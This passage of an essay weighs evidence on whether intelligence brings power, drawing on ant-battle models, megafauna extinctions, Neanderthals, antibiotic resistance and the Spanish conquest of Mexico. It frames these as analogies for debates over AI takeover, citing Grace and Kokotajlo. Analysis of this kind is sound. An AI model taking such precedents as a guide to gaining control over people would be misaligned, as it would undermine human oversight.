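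Experiments on fruit flies found that being better at learning can put animals at a disadvantage when they cannot use the ability. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki offered flies two kinds of jelly to lay eggs on, one made bitter with quinine. Some hours later they offered both kinds without quinine, and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the jelly that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which jelly had been bitter therefore left more descendants. After about 15 generations, the flies were much better at avoiding that jelly. *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003) reported that the larvae of these flies competed less well when food was short. Larvae do not lay eggs, so they had no chance to use the ability their parents had been bred for.

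Using the ability can also be harmful. In 2005, Mery and Kawecki found that flies that had just formed a long-term memory died sooner when deprived of water. Forming a shorter-lived kind of memory had no such effect.

### Predators and brain size in the wild

If predators favour larger brains, guppies should evolve smaller ones when they move to safer water. Mitchell, Vega-Trejo and Kotrschal (2020) expected this result in *Experimental translocations to low predation lead to non-parallel increases*. They studied descendants of guppies that other researchers had moved from a dangerous river in Trinidad to four streams without pike cichlids. After eight or nine years, roughly 15 generations, a team collected some of the fish and bred them in the laboratory for at least two more generations, so that differences in upbringing would not confuse the results.

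None of the four populations had clearly smaller brains than guppies from the original river. In two streams brains were about 12% larger. In a third they were 6% larger and in the fourth 2% smaller, but neither difference was statistically significant. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that food was plentiful while the new populations were still small, so the fish could sustain large brains for a time. They call this explanation highly speculative. They also infer, tentatively, from the variation between streams that brain size made little consistent difference to success in safe water, which leaves open whether it matters more in dangerous water.

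Other field studies also conflict. Male guppies from dangerous streams have heavier brains than males from safe ones, but males that grow up in a laboratory with signs of a predator also develop heavier brains, so some of the difference arises within a lifetime. Male killifish in Trinidad, by contrast, have smaller brains where there are predators.

Vega-Trejo and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of being eaten. They kept ordinary guppies, not bred for brain size, in a tank with a cichlid until 13 to 23% were left. Another group lived in transparent tanks at the sides, where they could see and smell the cichlid but were safe from it. Compared with the protected fish, the survivors had bigger brains for their size among large females but smaller ones among small females. Males again showed no difference. This partly supports the original result, for some females facing a predator, but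 does not show that large brains are an advantage in general.

### Lanchester's laws

Unlike guppies, which can only avoid cichlids, ants fight their enemies, often in large groups. A few strong ants may face many weak ones. In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published a mathematical way to compare strength with numbers, which biologists later applied to ants.

Let L be the number of large ants still alive and N the number of small ones. Each large ant kills small ants at rate a, and each small ant kills large ants at rate b. One large ant is worth a/b small ants.

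In a narrow tunnel, ants can fight only in pairs. The number of duels, D, is the size of the smaller group, and the spare members of the larger group wait their turn:

dL/dt = −bD  and  dN/dt = −aD

Dividing one equation by the other gives dL/dN = b/a. The large ants therefore lose b/a of an ant for every small ant they kill. If they start with L₀ ants against N₀ and both sides fight to the death, the large ants win when

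aL₀ > bN₀

This is the linear law, in which doubling the number of fighters is worth the same as doubling each one's strength.

On open ground, every ant can attack at once, and several can surround the same opponent. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are still alive:

dL/dt = −bN  and  dN/dt = −aL

Dividing again gives aL dL = bN dN, and integrating from the start of the battle gives

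a(L₀² − L²) = b(N₀² − N²)

The large ants now win when

aL₀² > bN₀²

Under the square law, doubling the number of fighters is worth as much as making each one four times as strong, because a bigger group kills faster and so faces fewer attackers for the rest of the battle.

If 20 large ants fight 200 small ones in a series of duels, the sides are evenly matched when each large ant is worth 200/20 = 10 small ants. In the open, each must be worth (200/20)² = 100. If a large ant is worth 50 small ones, the result depends on where they fight. In the tunnel, where they fight duels, the large ants kill all 200 opponents and lose only four, but in the open all 20 die and about 141 small ants survive.

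The square law suits gunfire better than it suits ants, as Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, point out. A soldier's rifle helps to kill the enemy but does not stop bullets. Ants grapple, so a stronger ant is both better at killing and harder to kill. Extra attackers also become less useful once a few of them are already biting the same victim. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons built these effects into the equations. In one version, the break-even value of a large ant is

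a/b = (N₀/L₀)^(θ/λ)

where θ measures how strongly numbers affect the result and λ how strongly individual fighting ability does. The square law has θ = 2 and λ = 1, and the linear law has θ = 1 and λ = 1. For ants that grapple, θ could be lower than 2 and λ higher than 1. Another version makes the killing rate level off as the odds grow. The table applies their formulas to the battle of 20 against 200.

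| How the ants fight | Small ants that each large ant must be worth |
|---|---|
| All attack at once (square law) | 100 |
| All attack at once, but the killing rate levels off, reaching half its maximum at odds of three to one | about 24 |
| Duels (linear law) | 10 |
| Numbers count as in the linear law, and strength also protects (θ = 1, λ = 2) | about 3 |

The individual strength needed to offset greater numbers can therefore vary about thirtyfold for the same two armies. Only observation can show which version applies to a given animal. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons note that records of human warfare generally do not fit the square law, even for battles in which armies could concentrate their attacks.

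### Knights, swordsmen and meat ants

In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) tested how terrain affects battles, first in the video game *Age of Empires II* and then with live ants. The game was useful because all soldiers of one type have the same strength, and the researchers could design a map and repeat the same battle on it.

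The strong soldiers were Teutonic Knights and the weak ones were Two-Handed Swordsmen. A single knight beat small groups of swordsmen but lost to five or more. On a featureless map, a small army of knights could defeat up to 50 swordsmen. On a map where strips of water forced the swordsmen into narrow gaps, nine knights could defeat up to 70, although each knight was no stronger than before.

For the live battles, Lymbery and colleagues used Australian meat ants, a native species about 8 mm long, and Argentine ants, an invasive species about 2 mm long that lives in huge colonies. A meat ant weighs nearly 40 times as much as an Argentine ant, and neither has a sting. When one ant of each species met, they often ignored each other, but the meat ant won every fight.

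The researchers then put 20 meat ants in a plastic container with between 5 and 200 Argentine ants. Some containers were bare, and others had narrow wooden strips glued to the floor to form lanes. More meat ants died as the number of opponents rose, but fewer died in the containers with lanes, as the theory predicts.

However, the obstacles did not change who won. Professional Pest Manager's *Ant Battles* reports that every Argentine ant died in every battle, even when they outnumbered the meat ants ten to one in the open. If the square law held exactly, each meat ant must have been worth more than 100 Argentine ants. If each extra attacker added less than the one before, a value of about 25 would have been enough. The experiment is good evidence that obstacles protect strong fighters from larger numbers, but the Argentine ants never outnumbered the meat ants by enough to win, so it cannot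 show how many Argentine ants equal one meat ant.

A study of two more evenly matched species comes closer. In *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals*, Santarlasci, Martelloni and colleagues (2014) put native European ants and a related invasive species together in open dishes 10 cm wide. The natives were slightly larger and stronger in duels. The invaders usually attacked first, and two or three of them ganged up on one native. The table gives the average number of survivors after five hours, from five battles at each size.

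| Natives against invaders at the start | Natives alive | Invaders alive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 against 10 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 against 10 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 5 against 13 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 against 14 | 2.2 | 10.6 |
| 5 against 15 | 1.4 | 12.6 |

Numbers eventually defeated strength, but only when the invaders far outnumbered the natives. In the even battles, 6.4 invaders died for every 2.4 natives. Under the linear law, that made a native worth about 2.7 invaders, so five natives should break even against about 13. The square law, fitted to the same battles, gives a break-even point of about seven. The natives did better than the invaders against ten and were overwhelmed only by 14 or more. There were only five battles of each kind, so the averages are shaky, and neither law explains why the result changed abruptly between 13 and 14. Still, numbers seem to have mattered less than the square law implies,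 even in an open dish.

Experiments with fire ants have given mixed results. Nicola Plowes and Eldridge Adams found in 2005 that deaths in their battles did not follow the square law. *Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat* describes a different experiment, in which more large fire ants died in open arenas, where small ants attacked them simultaneously. That result fits the square law.

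### Choosing the ground

The ant experiments compare strength with numbers. They do not test intelligence, because neither side was known to be more intelligent and the researchers, not the ants, chose the arenas. They are relevant to intelligence because they show how much a competitor could gain by choosing where to fight.

Under the square law, 20 large ants fighting 200 small ones must each be worth 100 of the enemy to match them. Suppose a planner could place the large ants at the mouth of a passage that lets the small ones through in ten separate groups of 20. Each group has a strength of b × 20², or 400b, where b is the fighting value of one small ant. Together the ten groups have a strength of 4,000b, compared with 40,000b for a single force of 200. Each large ant now needs to be worth only ten small ones, although the planner has neither added fighters nor made any of them stronger.

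Ants get some of this benefit without planning. The fire-ant researchers found more large workers in traps below ground, where tunnels favour strong fighters, than in traps on the surface. Evolution can also favour numbers. The University of Maryland's *Ant Societies Rose by Trading Individual Protection for Collective Power* describes research linking thinner armour on each worker to larger colonies. But natural selection matches fighters to terrain far more slowly than a planner can.

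Argentine ants lose to meat ants in the laboratory but often dominate disturbed land in Australia, where people have removed the undergrowth and fallen wood. Open ground may help them use their numbers, but clearing land also drives out some native species directly, which could explain their dominance too. Lymbery and colleagues suggest that land managers put natural debris back to help the larger native ants, according to the University of Western Australia's *Ant wars* (2023). The battles in plastic containers support the idea, but the researchers did not test it on a real invasion.

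Ants also compete without fighting. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons mention species that find food faster, forage at temperatures their rivals cannot stand, or trap rivals inside their nests. In human conflicts, the other side can plan too. At Thermopylae in 480 BCE, a small Greek force held a narrow pass against a far larger Persian army until the Persians learned of a path through the mountains and used it to get behind the Greeks.

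## How humans displaced large animals, and why microbes remain

Mammoths could learn to run away from people with spears, but a thicker hide or faster breeding had to evolve over many generations. In elephants, their closest living relatives, a generation takes about 25 years. If this slow adaptation explains how people displaced much larger animals, people should do much worse against fast-breeding bacteria.

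### Large carnivores in East Africa

Several million years ago East Africa had bears, sabre-toothed cats and giant otters, as well as the kinds of cats, dogs and hyenas that live there today. In *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020) studied why so many of these species died out. They used 279 fossil records of 88 carnivore species from the last four million years. Only nine of those species still live in the region.

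The team estimated how extinction rates changed for carnivores above 21 kg and for those below it. They then tested how well temperature, rainfall, water shortage, forest cover and hominin brain size could explain the changes. Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. Their brains grew from under 500 cm³ to around 1,500 cm³ over this period.

The extinction rate of small carnivores stayed steady, but that of large carnivores rose sharply. Larger hominin brains and shrinking forests each accounted for the rise far better than temperature or rainfall did. Brain size and forest cover were so closely correlated (R² = 0.87) that it was impossible to tell from the fossils alone which was responsible.

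To separate them, the researchers looked at where carnivores live in Africa now. Large species make up a smaller share of carnivores where human influence is stronger and where more rain falls, while forest cover has no consistent effect. From these patterns, they calculated that past changes in climate and vegetation should have left the share of large carnivores almost constant, but it fell steadily. They also checked North America, where forests shrank too, yet large species rose from 34–37% of carnivores to 42–43%.

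This is good evidence that forest cover was not the cause, but weaker evidence that brain size was. Human influence today includes farms, roads and guns, which early hominins did not have. Hominin numbers, tools and running ability probably also increased over the four million years, and any of these might fit the extinctions about as well as brain size does.

Faurby and colleagues think hominins first harmed large carnivores by scavenging and by driving them away from their kills, as people in Cameroon still do with lions. This did not require hominins to beat a sabre-toothed cat in a fight. Thorny branches would have been useless for hunting but might have driven a predator off a carcass. Small carnivores would have lost little to this theft because they eat many small animals quickly. The team also tested whether brain size began to matter only later, for example after hominins started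 making stone tools about 3.3 million years ago. A model in which brain size mattered throughout did somewhat better, which slightly favours theft over hunting as the original cause.

### The loss of the largest plant-eaters

Much heavier losses came later, when modern humans spread around the world. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) lists 57 species of plant-eating land mammal weighing a tonne or more. Only 11 survived to the year 1000, including the elephants, the hippopotamus and the giraffe. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and the largest marsupials all died out.

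Some evidence suggests that climate was the cause. The last ice age brought abrupt swings in temperature, and several species declined and lost territory as their habitats changed. DNA preserved in Arctic soils also links some changes in animal populations to climate. However, Svenning and colleagues note that earlier ice ages were just as severe and did not kill off large animals in this way. Most of the lost species lived in temperate or tropical places, and small animals and plants suffered few extinctions.

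The dates also fit human arrival better than any single change in climate. Most of the losses in Australia and New Guinea came 60,000 to 40,000 years ago, and those in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. The large animals of Madagascar lasted until about 1,000 years ago and those of New Zealand until about 600 years ago, and the climate was fairly stable at both times.

Lake mud gives more precise dates for some places. Certain fungi grow on the dung of large plant-eaters, so a drop in fungal spores indicates that the animals had become scarce. In eastern North America, the spores declined during a mild period, before the cold spell that some researchers blame for the extinctions. Growth layers in the tusks of mastodons, which were elephant-like animals, show that they matured earlier during the species' last thousand years, which suggests that they were not short of food.

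Svenning and colleagues conclude that people were the main cause of the extinctions and that climate had little effect. Many researchers take a weaker position, although most now accept that people at least contributed. The evidence also has gaps. Archaeologists have found no sites in Australia or New Guinea where people killed the extinct animals, and nobody knows exactly how hunting caused extinction in each region.

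Hunters did not need to kill large animals quickly to wipe them out. Suppose a species can increase by 5% a year and hunters take 6%. The population then shrinks by about 1% a year, so that after a thousand years

100,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4

animals are left out of 100,000. Few hunters would have noticed the decline in their own lifetimes. This agrees with evidence from South America, where sites at which people killed now-extinct animals span about 10,000 years.

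Africa and southern Asia lost fewer large species than other regions. One explanation is that animals there had evolved alongside hominins, whose hunting improved gradually, so the animals had time to adapt or the most vulnerable kinds had already died out. Another is that parasites and diseases adapted to humans were common in those regions and kept human numbers down. Earlier kinds of human also hunted very large animals but did not cause losses on the same scale. Svenning and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger populations and more advanced culture of modern humans.

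### Did larger brains help the animals survive?

Intelligence might also have helped the animals that people hunted. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. Brains do not fossilise, so the researchers measured the space inside 3,616 skulls and adjusted for body size.

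The survivors had larger brains, but how much larger depends on the comparison:

| What the comparison allows for | How much larger the survivors' brains were |
|---|---|
| Body size | 83% |
| Body size and broad group, such as carnivores or primates | 53% |
| Body size and the full family tree | 14% |

The first figure is misleadingly high. Sloths, armadillos and marsupials, which have small brains for their size, lost nearly all their giant species, but they also lived mainly in South America and Australia, where animals had no experience of human hunters when people arrived. Some of the apparent benefit of a large brain may therefore come from living elsewhere. The 14% figure is based on comparing species with their relatives, which removes much of this problem, though not all of it.

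Body size mattered more than brain size for a species' survival. A model using body size and the family tree accounted for 81% of the variation in survival, and adding brain size raised this to 84%. The comparison cannot show whether large brains helped animals avoid hunters or cope with a changing climate. A larger brain seems to have given some protection against a predator, as with the female guppies, but mammoths died out despite their large brains.

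### The cognitive niche

Tooby and DeVore (1987), in *The Reconstruction of Hominid Behavioral Evolution*, argued that an account of human origins must explain why humans did not remain like chimpanzees or gorillas. Factors that affected all apes equally cannot explain this difference. They proposed that humans entered a "cognitive niche", in which they live by reasoning and cooperation.

Nearly all food except fruit is part of another organism that benefits from keeping it, so both plants and animals have evolved defences. Other species have to evolve a better liver to cope with a poisonous root, but people can soak the root until it is safe to eat. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Forever Fresh…from the archives* calls these improvised methods "surprise attacks". Elephants go through only about 40 generations in a thousand years of being hunted, which leaves them little time to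 evolve defences against new hunting methods.

Pinker adds that language multiplies the value of such inventions, because a hunter can tell others how a trap works and still know it himself. He also cites research showing that men in hunter-gatherer societies eat more food than they produce until they are 18. Their production peaks at 32 and stays high until 45, well after most men are at their fastest. If hunting depended mostly on speed and strength, production should peak earlier. The late peak is evidence for the value of knowledge, though it does not show whether the hunters acquired that knowledge themselves or learned it from older men.

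Some animals can also respond within a lifetime. Hal Whitehead and colleagues studied the logbooks of nineteenth-century American whaling ships in the North Pacific. They reported in 2021 that the rate at which whalers harpooned the sperm whales they sighted fell by 58% within a few years of the first hunts in a region. That was too fast for evolution, and the researchers think the whales learned from one another how to avoid the boats, for example by swimming upwind. Sperm whales have the largest brains of any animal, but they could not devise a defence against the steamships and explosive harpoons that came later.

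### Throwing and running

Humans displaced large animals partly because of their bodies. Hominins walked upright about four million years ago, long before the oldest known stone tools and before most of the growth in brain size. With their hands free, they could carry things and strike from a distance. Tooby and DeVore suggest that this, or the use of tools, may be why hominins lost the large canine teeth that males of other ape species use to fight.

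People also throw much better than other apes. Neil Roach and colleagues reported in 2013 that the human shoulder stores energy like a spring as the arm goes back and releases it during the throw. Chimpanzees are stronger, but they throw only about a third as fast as a trained twelve-year-old boy. A hunter with a spear or a stone can injure an animal from beyond the reach of its horns.

Humans also have a physical advantage in endurance. An antelope outruns a person over a short distance but overheats if it has to keep running, while people cool themselves by sweating. Eugène Morin and Bruce Winterhalder collected nearly 400 historical accounts of hunters running after their prey until it was exhausted, and calculated in 2024 that this could be an efficient way to get meat. This kind of hunting also takes skill, because the hunters must track an animal that is often out of sight.

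An upright body was not enough by itself for hominins to spread beyond Africa. Australopithecines, early hominins with brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's, walked upright there for more than two million years, and there is no evidence that they ever reached another continent. But modern humans already had spears and fire when they reached Australia or the Americas. These count as physical advantages over the animals there because people had them from the first encounter.

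### Individual intelligence or accumulated culture?

Franklin's sailors starved on King William Island because they lacked what the Inuit knew. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Joseph Henrich, who also wrote about the sailors with Boyd and Richerson, imagines fifty people and fifty capuchin monkeys parachuting without equipment into an African forest that neither group knows. He expects more monkeys than people to be alive after two years.

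Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that individual intelligence is not what makes people powerful. Grace imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average person in modern America who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob benefits from thousands of years of other people's discoveries, and from banks and communications that let many strangers work together. Grace writes that human intelligence without this inheritance produces "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". So an AI system as clever as one person would not automatically have the power of human society, although Grace expects AI systems to be good at absorbing what people have written down.

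Copying other people does not automatically make a population more successful. Boyd and colleagues explain why with a simple model. Suppose the right behaviour brings a benefit b, and working it out for oneself costs c. A person who works it out gains b − c. An imitator pays nothing but has only a probability q of copying behaviour that still suits the current conditions, and so gains qb on average. When imitators are rare, q is high and copying pays. As they become common, more of them copy other imitators whose information is out of date, and q falls until

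qb = b − c

At that point everyone gains b − c, exactly what they would gain if nobody copied at all.

For culture to make a population better off, it must therefore help people produce useful knowledge as well as spread it. Boyd and colleagues suggest several ways this can happen. People can work things out when that is easy and copy others when it is hard. They can inherit a good design and make small improvements to it. They can also combine features copied from several successful people, without knowing why each feature works.

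The rudder on Greenland's kayaks came from one hunter's reasoning, an accident and many other people's improvements. In 1824 an Inuit hunter, Jens Reimer, wanted to shoot from his kayak, but it veered off course whenever he put down the paddle to aim. He fixed a partly submerged board to the stern, copying the rudders of European ships. It was noisy and often broke. Younger hunters imitated him but made poor rudders, which they hid below the waterline out of embarrassment. The rudders worked better there, and other hunters improved the design over the next fifty years.

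People often follow useful practices they do not understand. In Fiji, taboos stop pregnant women from eating the fish most likely to poison them, yet the women give quite different explanations for the rule. Children copy every step an adult takes to open a puzzle box, including pointless ones. Chimpanzees tend to skip the pointless steps and so open the box more efficiently. But copying every step is useful when a tool or recipe is too complicated for the learner to judge which steps matter.

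Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether young children are generally more intelligent than apes or mainly better at learning from others. They gave the same set of tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Physical tasks included tracking hidden food, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool. Social tasks included following someone's gaze and copying a solution an adult had shown them.

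On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both gave about 68% correct answers and orangutans 59%. Chimpanzees were better than the children at adding quantities and at using a stick to reach a reward. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74% and the apes 33–36%. If humans had more of every mental ability, the children should have done better than the apes on both kinds of task.

The social tasks may have favoured the children, because a human always gave the cues. The chimpanzees were also much older, at ten years on average, and human adults would have done far better than toddlers on the physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues expected this gap between adults and toddlers, because they think children use their early social skills to learn other skills from their culture.

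One objection is that culture itself requires intelligence. If intelligence is the ability to learn, predict and plan, then it includes learning from other people, and the children's high scores on the social tasks are evidence that they are more intelligent in one important respect. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, describe the ape ancestor of humans as already highly intelligent, so cumulative culture began with an unusually intelligent animal.

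Grace's example also compares two humans, Alice and Bob, who have similar brains, so as expected, culture accounts for most of the difference between them. If Bob has a dog, it lives in the same house and hears the same language but cannot learn to order a drink, mainly because it is less intelligent. Intelligence and culture each matter more when there is plenty of the other, as with skill and pieces in chess. Grace is therefore right that a clever individual has little power alone, but this does not show that intelligence was unimportant to the success of the species.

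### Neanderthals

Neanderthals are harder to explain, because their brains were about as large as ours. They lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years, survived earlier ice ages, and hunted elephants. They were stockier than modern humans and probably stronger. Yet they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans settling in Europe.

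Genetic evidence suggests that there were very few Neanderthals. Liming Li, Joshua Akey and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the population had the genetic diversity of only about 2,400 breeding individuals. The true number was probably several times higher, but the groups were small and scattered. Thorin, a Neanderthal man found in the Rhône valley of France, came from a line that seems to have exchanged no genes with other Neanderthals for about 50,000 years. A Neanderthal woman from Siberia had parents as closely related as half-siblings.

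Harmful mutations accumulate in small populations because natural selection removes them less efficiently. Kelley Harris and Rasmus Nielsen simulated this process in 2016 and estimated that Neanderthals were at least 40% less fit than modern humans, meaning they would have left fewer surviving children. Small, isolated groups also have fewer people to invent things and fewer neighbours to learn from. Modern humans could therefore have replaced Neanderthals without being cleverer as individuals.

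Neanderthals might still have differed from us mentally in ways that can't be seen from brain size. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported that the modern human version of the gene TKTL1 leads to more nerve cells in the front of the developing brain than the Neanderthal version does. But other researchers pointed out that some living people carry the older version, and nobody has shown that the gene affected how Neanderthals thought.

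Some groups of modern humans also died out. People who lived at Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in the Czech Republic about 45,000 years ago belonged to a small population with no living descendants. Modern humans and Neanderthals also had children together, mostly between about 50,500 and 43,500 years ago, according to a 2024 study by Leonardo Iasi and colleagues. Most people with ancestry from outside Africa still have 1–2% Neanderthal DNA. Modern humans therefore partly absorbed the Neanderthals, and modern humans' larger, better-connected populations explain the Neanderthals' disappearance at least as well as greater intelligence does.

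### Bacteria and smallpox

Bacteria have no brains, but they evolve faster than people can develop drugs. If they divide every half hour, they go through 40 generations in 20 hours, as many as elephants do in a thousand years. An infection can also contain billions of bacteria, so a rare mutation that protects against a drug may be present before treatment starts.

Penicillin came into general use in the mid-1940s. The microbiologist Mary Barber found that 14% of *Staphylococcus aureus* infections, a common cause of infected wounds, were resistant to it at one London hospital in 1946. By 1948 the figure was 59%. The resistant bacteria made an enzyme that broke the drug down. Chemists responded with methicillin, a form of penicillin that the enzyme could not easily destroy. In 1961, within about two years of its launch, Patricia Jevons reported bacteria resistant to methicillin too.

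Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to one another, even between species. A useful gene can spread much as a good harpoon design spreads among hunters, although no bacterium understands what the gene does. Researchers estimated that resistant bacteria directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021.

Planning can still make evolution's task much harder. Suppose one bacterium in 10⁸ is resistant to drug A and one in 10⁹ to drug B, which is roughly the situation with two important drugs for tuberculosis. In a patient with 10⁹ bacteria, about ten will resist A and one will resist B. If the two kinds of resistance arise independently, the expected number that resist both is

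10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁸

or one bacterium in a hundred million such patients. Doctors therefore treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. The method fails when patients receive only one effective drug at a time, because bacteria can then acquire one kind of resistance after the other. Strains that resist both drugs are now common in some countries.

People defeated smallpox completely. It killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century and still caused more than ten million cases a year when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign in 1967. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

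The campaign succeeded partly because its leaders changed their method. Vaccinating almost everyone was slow and expensive. When vaccine ran short in eastern Nigeria in 1966, the American doctor William Foege and his colleagues looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one, which stopped the disease from spreading. Other countries adopted the method. It required good reporting and cooperation between governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

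Smallpox was also an unusually easy target. The virus infected only humans, so it could not survive in animals and return later. Nearly everyone who could pass it on had a visible rash, and the vaccine gave long-lasting protection. David Kennedy and Andrew Read argued in 2017 that microbes seldom evolve resistance to vaccines for two reasons. A vaccine usually works before the microbes have multiplied, so there are few in which a mutation for resistance could occur. It also trains the immune system to attack many parts of the microbe, and a single mutation cannot change them all. The smallpox vaccine thus shared some benefits of a combination of drugs.

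The two cases show that fast evolution defeats human invention when large numbers of microbes survive each attack and can produce many mutations. People did far better against smallpox, where they could keep those numbers low and leave the virus no host in which to persist.

### What counts as winning

Grace observes that elephants are much more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them, and have no obvious advantage over them in controlling the environment. This is a fair objection to the claim that intelligence always brings power. However, elephants and gnats hardly compete. They eat different things, and an elephant would gain little by getting rid of gnats even if it could. Human hunters were in direct conflict with mammoths because they wanted to eat them.

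Whether humans have won also depends on the measure. The biomass figures below are estimates of the carbon in living things that Yinon Bar-On and colleagues published in 2018.

| Measure | Humans | Large wild animals | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Decide how much land most large animals have | Little influence over people's decisions | No plans, but large effects on human health and food |
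| Numbers | About 8 billion | Under 500,000 African elephants | Around 10³⁰ |
| Biomass | 0.06 billion tonnes | 0.007 billion tonnes for all wild mammals | About 70 billion tonnes |
| Survival so far | About 300,000 years | Most of the largest species have died out | More than 3 billion years |

Humans are ahead of large wild animals in control, numbers and biomass. But bacteria outweigh people by more than a thousand to one and have existed about ten thousand times as long. People can kill the bacteria in a wound or a water supply, but they could not rid the planet of bacteria. They would not survive if they did, because crops and human digestion depend on bacteria.

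Numbers and survival can also be poor guides to power. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, is extinct, but there are more than a billion cattle, and livestock together outweigh humanity. Cattle are so abundant because people breed them, and people also decide when they die. Neanderthals are extinct, but their DNA is probably more abundant now than when they were alive, because billions of people carry a little of it.

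The argument about superintelligence concerns who decides what happens to whom, so the measure that matters most for it is control. By that measure, people have clearly beaten elephants and gorillas. People also control the remaining smallpox virus, which officially exists only in two secure laboratories, one each in the United States and Russia.

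## The Spanish conquest of Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, while the Mexica, usually called the Aztecs, had an empire of several million people. Smallpox first reached central Mexico with a later Spanish expedition in 1520. The following year Cortés's force and a much larger army of indigenous allies captured the Mexica capital, Tenochtitlan. People on both sides could reason, plan and copy their enemies, so neither had the lead in intelligence that humans had over mammoths.

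In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo treats the conquest as evidence that a small group with modest advantages can take over a large society. Many historians doubt that a small group conquered Mexico, since nearly everyone who fought on the winning side was indigenous.

### From the coast to the capital

Cortés's licence from Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, allowed him to explore and to bring back captives as workers, but not to conquer. He anchored off the Gulf coast in April 1519 with 13 horses and a few cannon, disabled his ships so that his men could not go home, and marched inland.

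Cortés depended on Malinche, an indigenous woman who spoke Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica. She could translate Nahuatl into Maya, which one of the Spaniards could then translate into Spanish. The soldier Bernal Díaz del Castillo wrote that without her the Spaniards could not have understood the language of Mexico (quoted in Fitch, 2004, *Some Interpretive Ideas*).

Malinche also understood the politics. At Cempoala, near the coast, the ruler complained about the Mexica and proposed an alliance. Mexica tax collectors then arrived and warned the city against the Spaniards. According to Fitch's *Divisions and Conflicts between the Tlaxacalans and the Mexicas* (2004), Malinche understood the quarrel immediately. Cortés promised to protect the city, but he let the tax collectors go with a friendly message for their emperor, Moctezuma.

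Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Mexica, lay farther inland. The Tlaxcalans at first fought the Spaniards and killed two of their horses. Xicotencatl the Elder saw the newcomers as possible allies, while his son wanted to drive them out. After losing many warriors, the Tlaxcalans followed the father and allied with the Spaniards. Kokotajlo dates this alliance to the following year, which makes the Spaniards seem to have had less help than they did. Large numbers of Cempoalans and Tlaxcalans were already with Cortés when he approached the capital.

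On the way, the army killed many people in Cholula, a city allied with the Mexica. Cortés wrote that he attacked to prevent an ambush. In *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), the historian Matthew Restall argues that the Tlaxcalans planned the massacre to punish Cholula for leaving an alliance with them. In Fitch's account, the Tlaxcalans urged an attack and Cortés gave the signal.

The Spaniards entered Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000 people, on 8 November 1519. Cortés claimed that he took Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for months. Restall rejects this account in *When Montezuma Met Cortés*. According to Cañizares-Esguerra's review of the book, Restall thinks Moctezuma led the Spaniards to the city, lodged them near his zoo and displayed them as curiosities.

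The zoo theory is speculative, but Restall has good reason to distrust the hostage story. McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, describes Cortés's letters to the king as legal briefs rather than histories. Cortés had disobeyed the governor and needed the king's approval. If Moctezuma had already submitted to Spain, the war that followed was the suppression of a revolt. Cortés did tell his troops that they were fighting provinces that had "rebelled".

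Another famous story that has a similar weakness is that the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods. *Burying the White Gods* (2003) names Francisco López de Gómara, once Cortés's secretary, as one of the first to print it. He published it in 1552 and had never been to the Americas.

### The defeat of 1520

In the spring of 1520, Velázquez sent a force about twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés left some men in the capital, marched to the coast, beat the force in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his army. While he was away, the Spaniards in Tenochtitlan massacred nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés returned to the city and was trapped there with the rest of his men.

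The Mexica now used the terrain against the Spaniards. Only causeways joined the island to the shore, and bridges spanned the gaps in them. The Mexica broke the bridges and attacked from the water. Cortés had his men build a wooden bridge that forty people could carry, and on the night of 30 June they tried to slip away. They crossed the first gap, but watchmen raised the alarm before they reached the second. Mexica warriors attacked by land and from the lake, and the Spaniards lost all their cannon.

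In the letter quoted in Fitch's *Cortes on La Noche Triste or the Night of Sorrows* (2004), Cortés put his losses at 150 Spaniards, 45 horses and 2,000 allies. Fitch writes in the overview that Cortés lost two-thirds of his men. The two figures can't both be right, because Cortés probably had more than a thousand Spaniards after absorbing the force sent to arrest him.

The survivors fled to Tlaxcala, wounded and under attack. Cuitláhuac, who had become the Mexica ruler, tried to unite the other states against the Spanish. Maxixcatzin, a Tlaxcalan lord, persuaded his people to stay loyal to them. If the Tlaxcalans had decided otherwise, the expedition would very likely have ended there.

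### Smallpox

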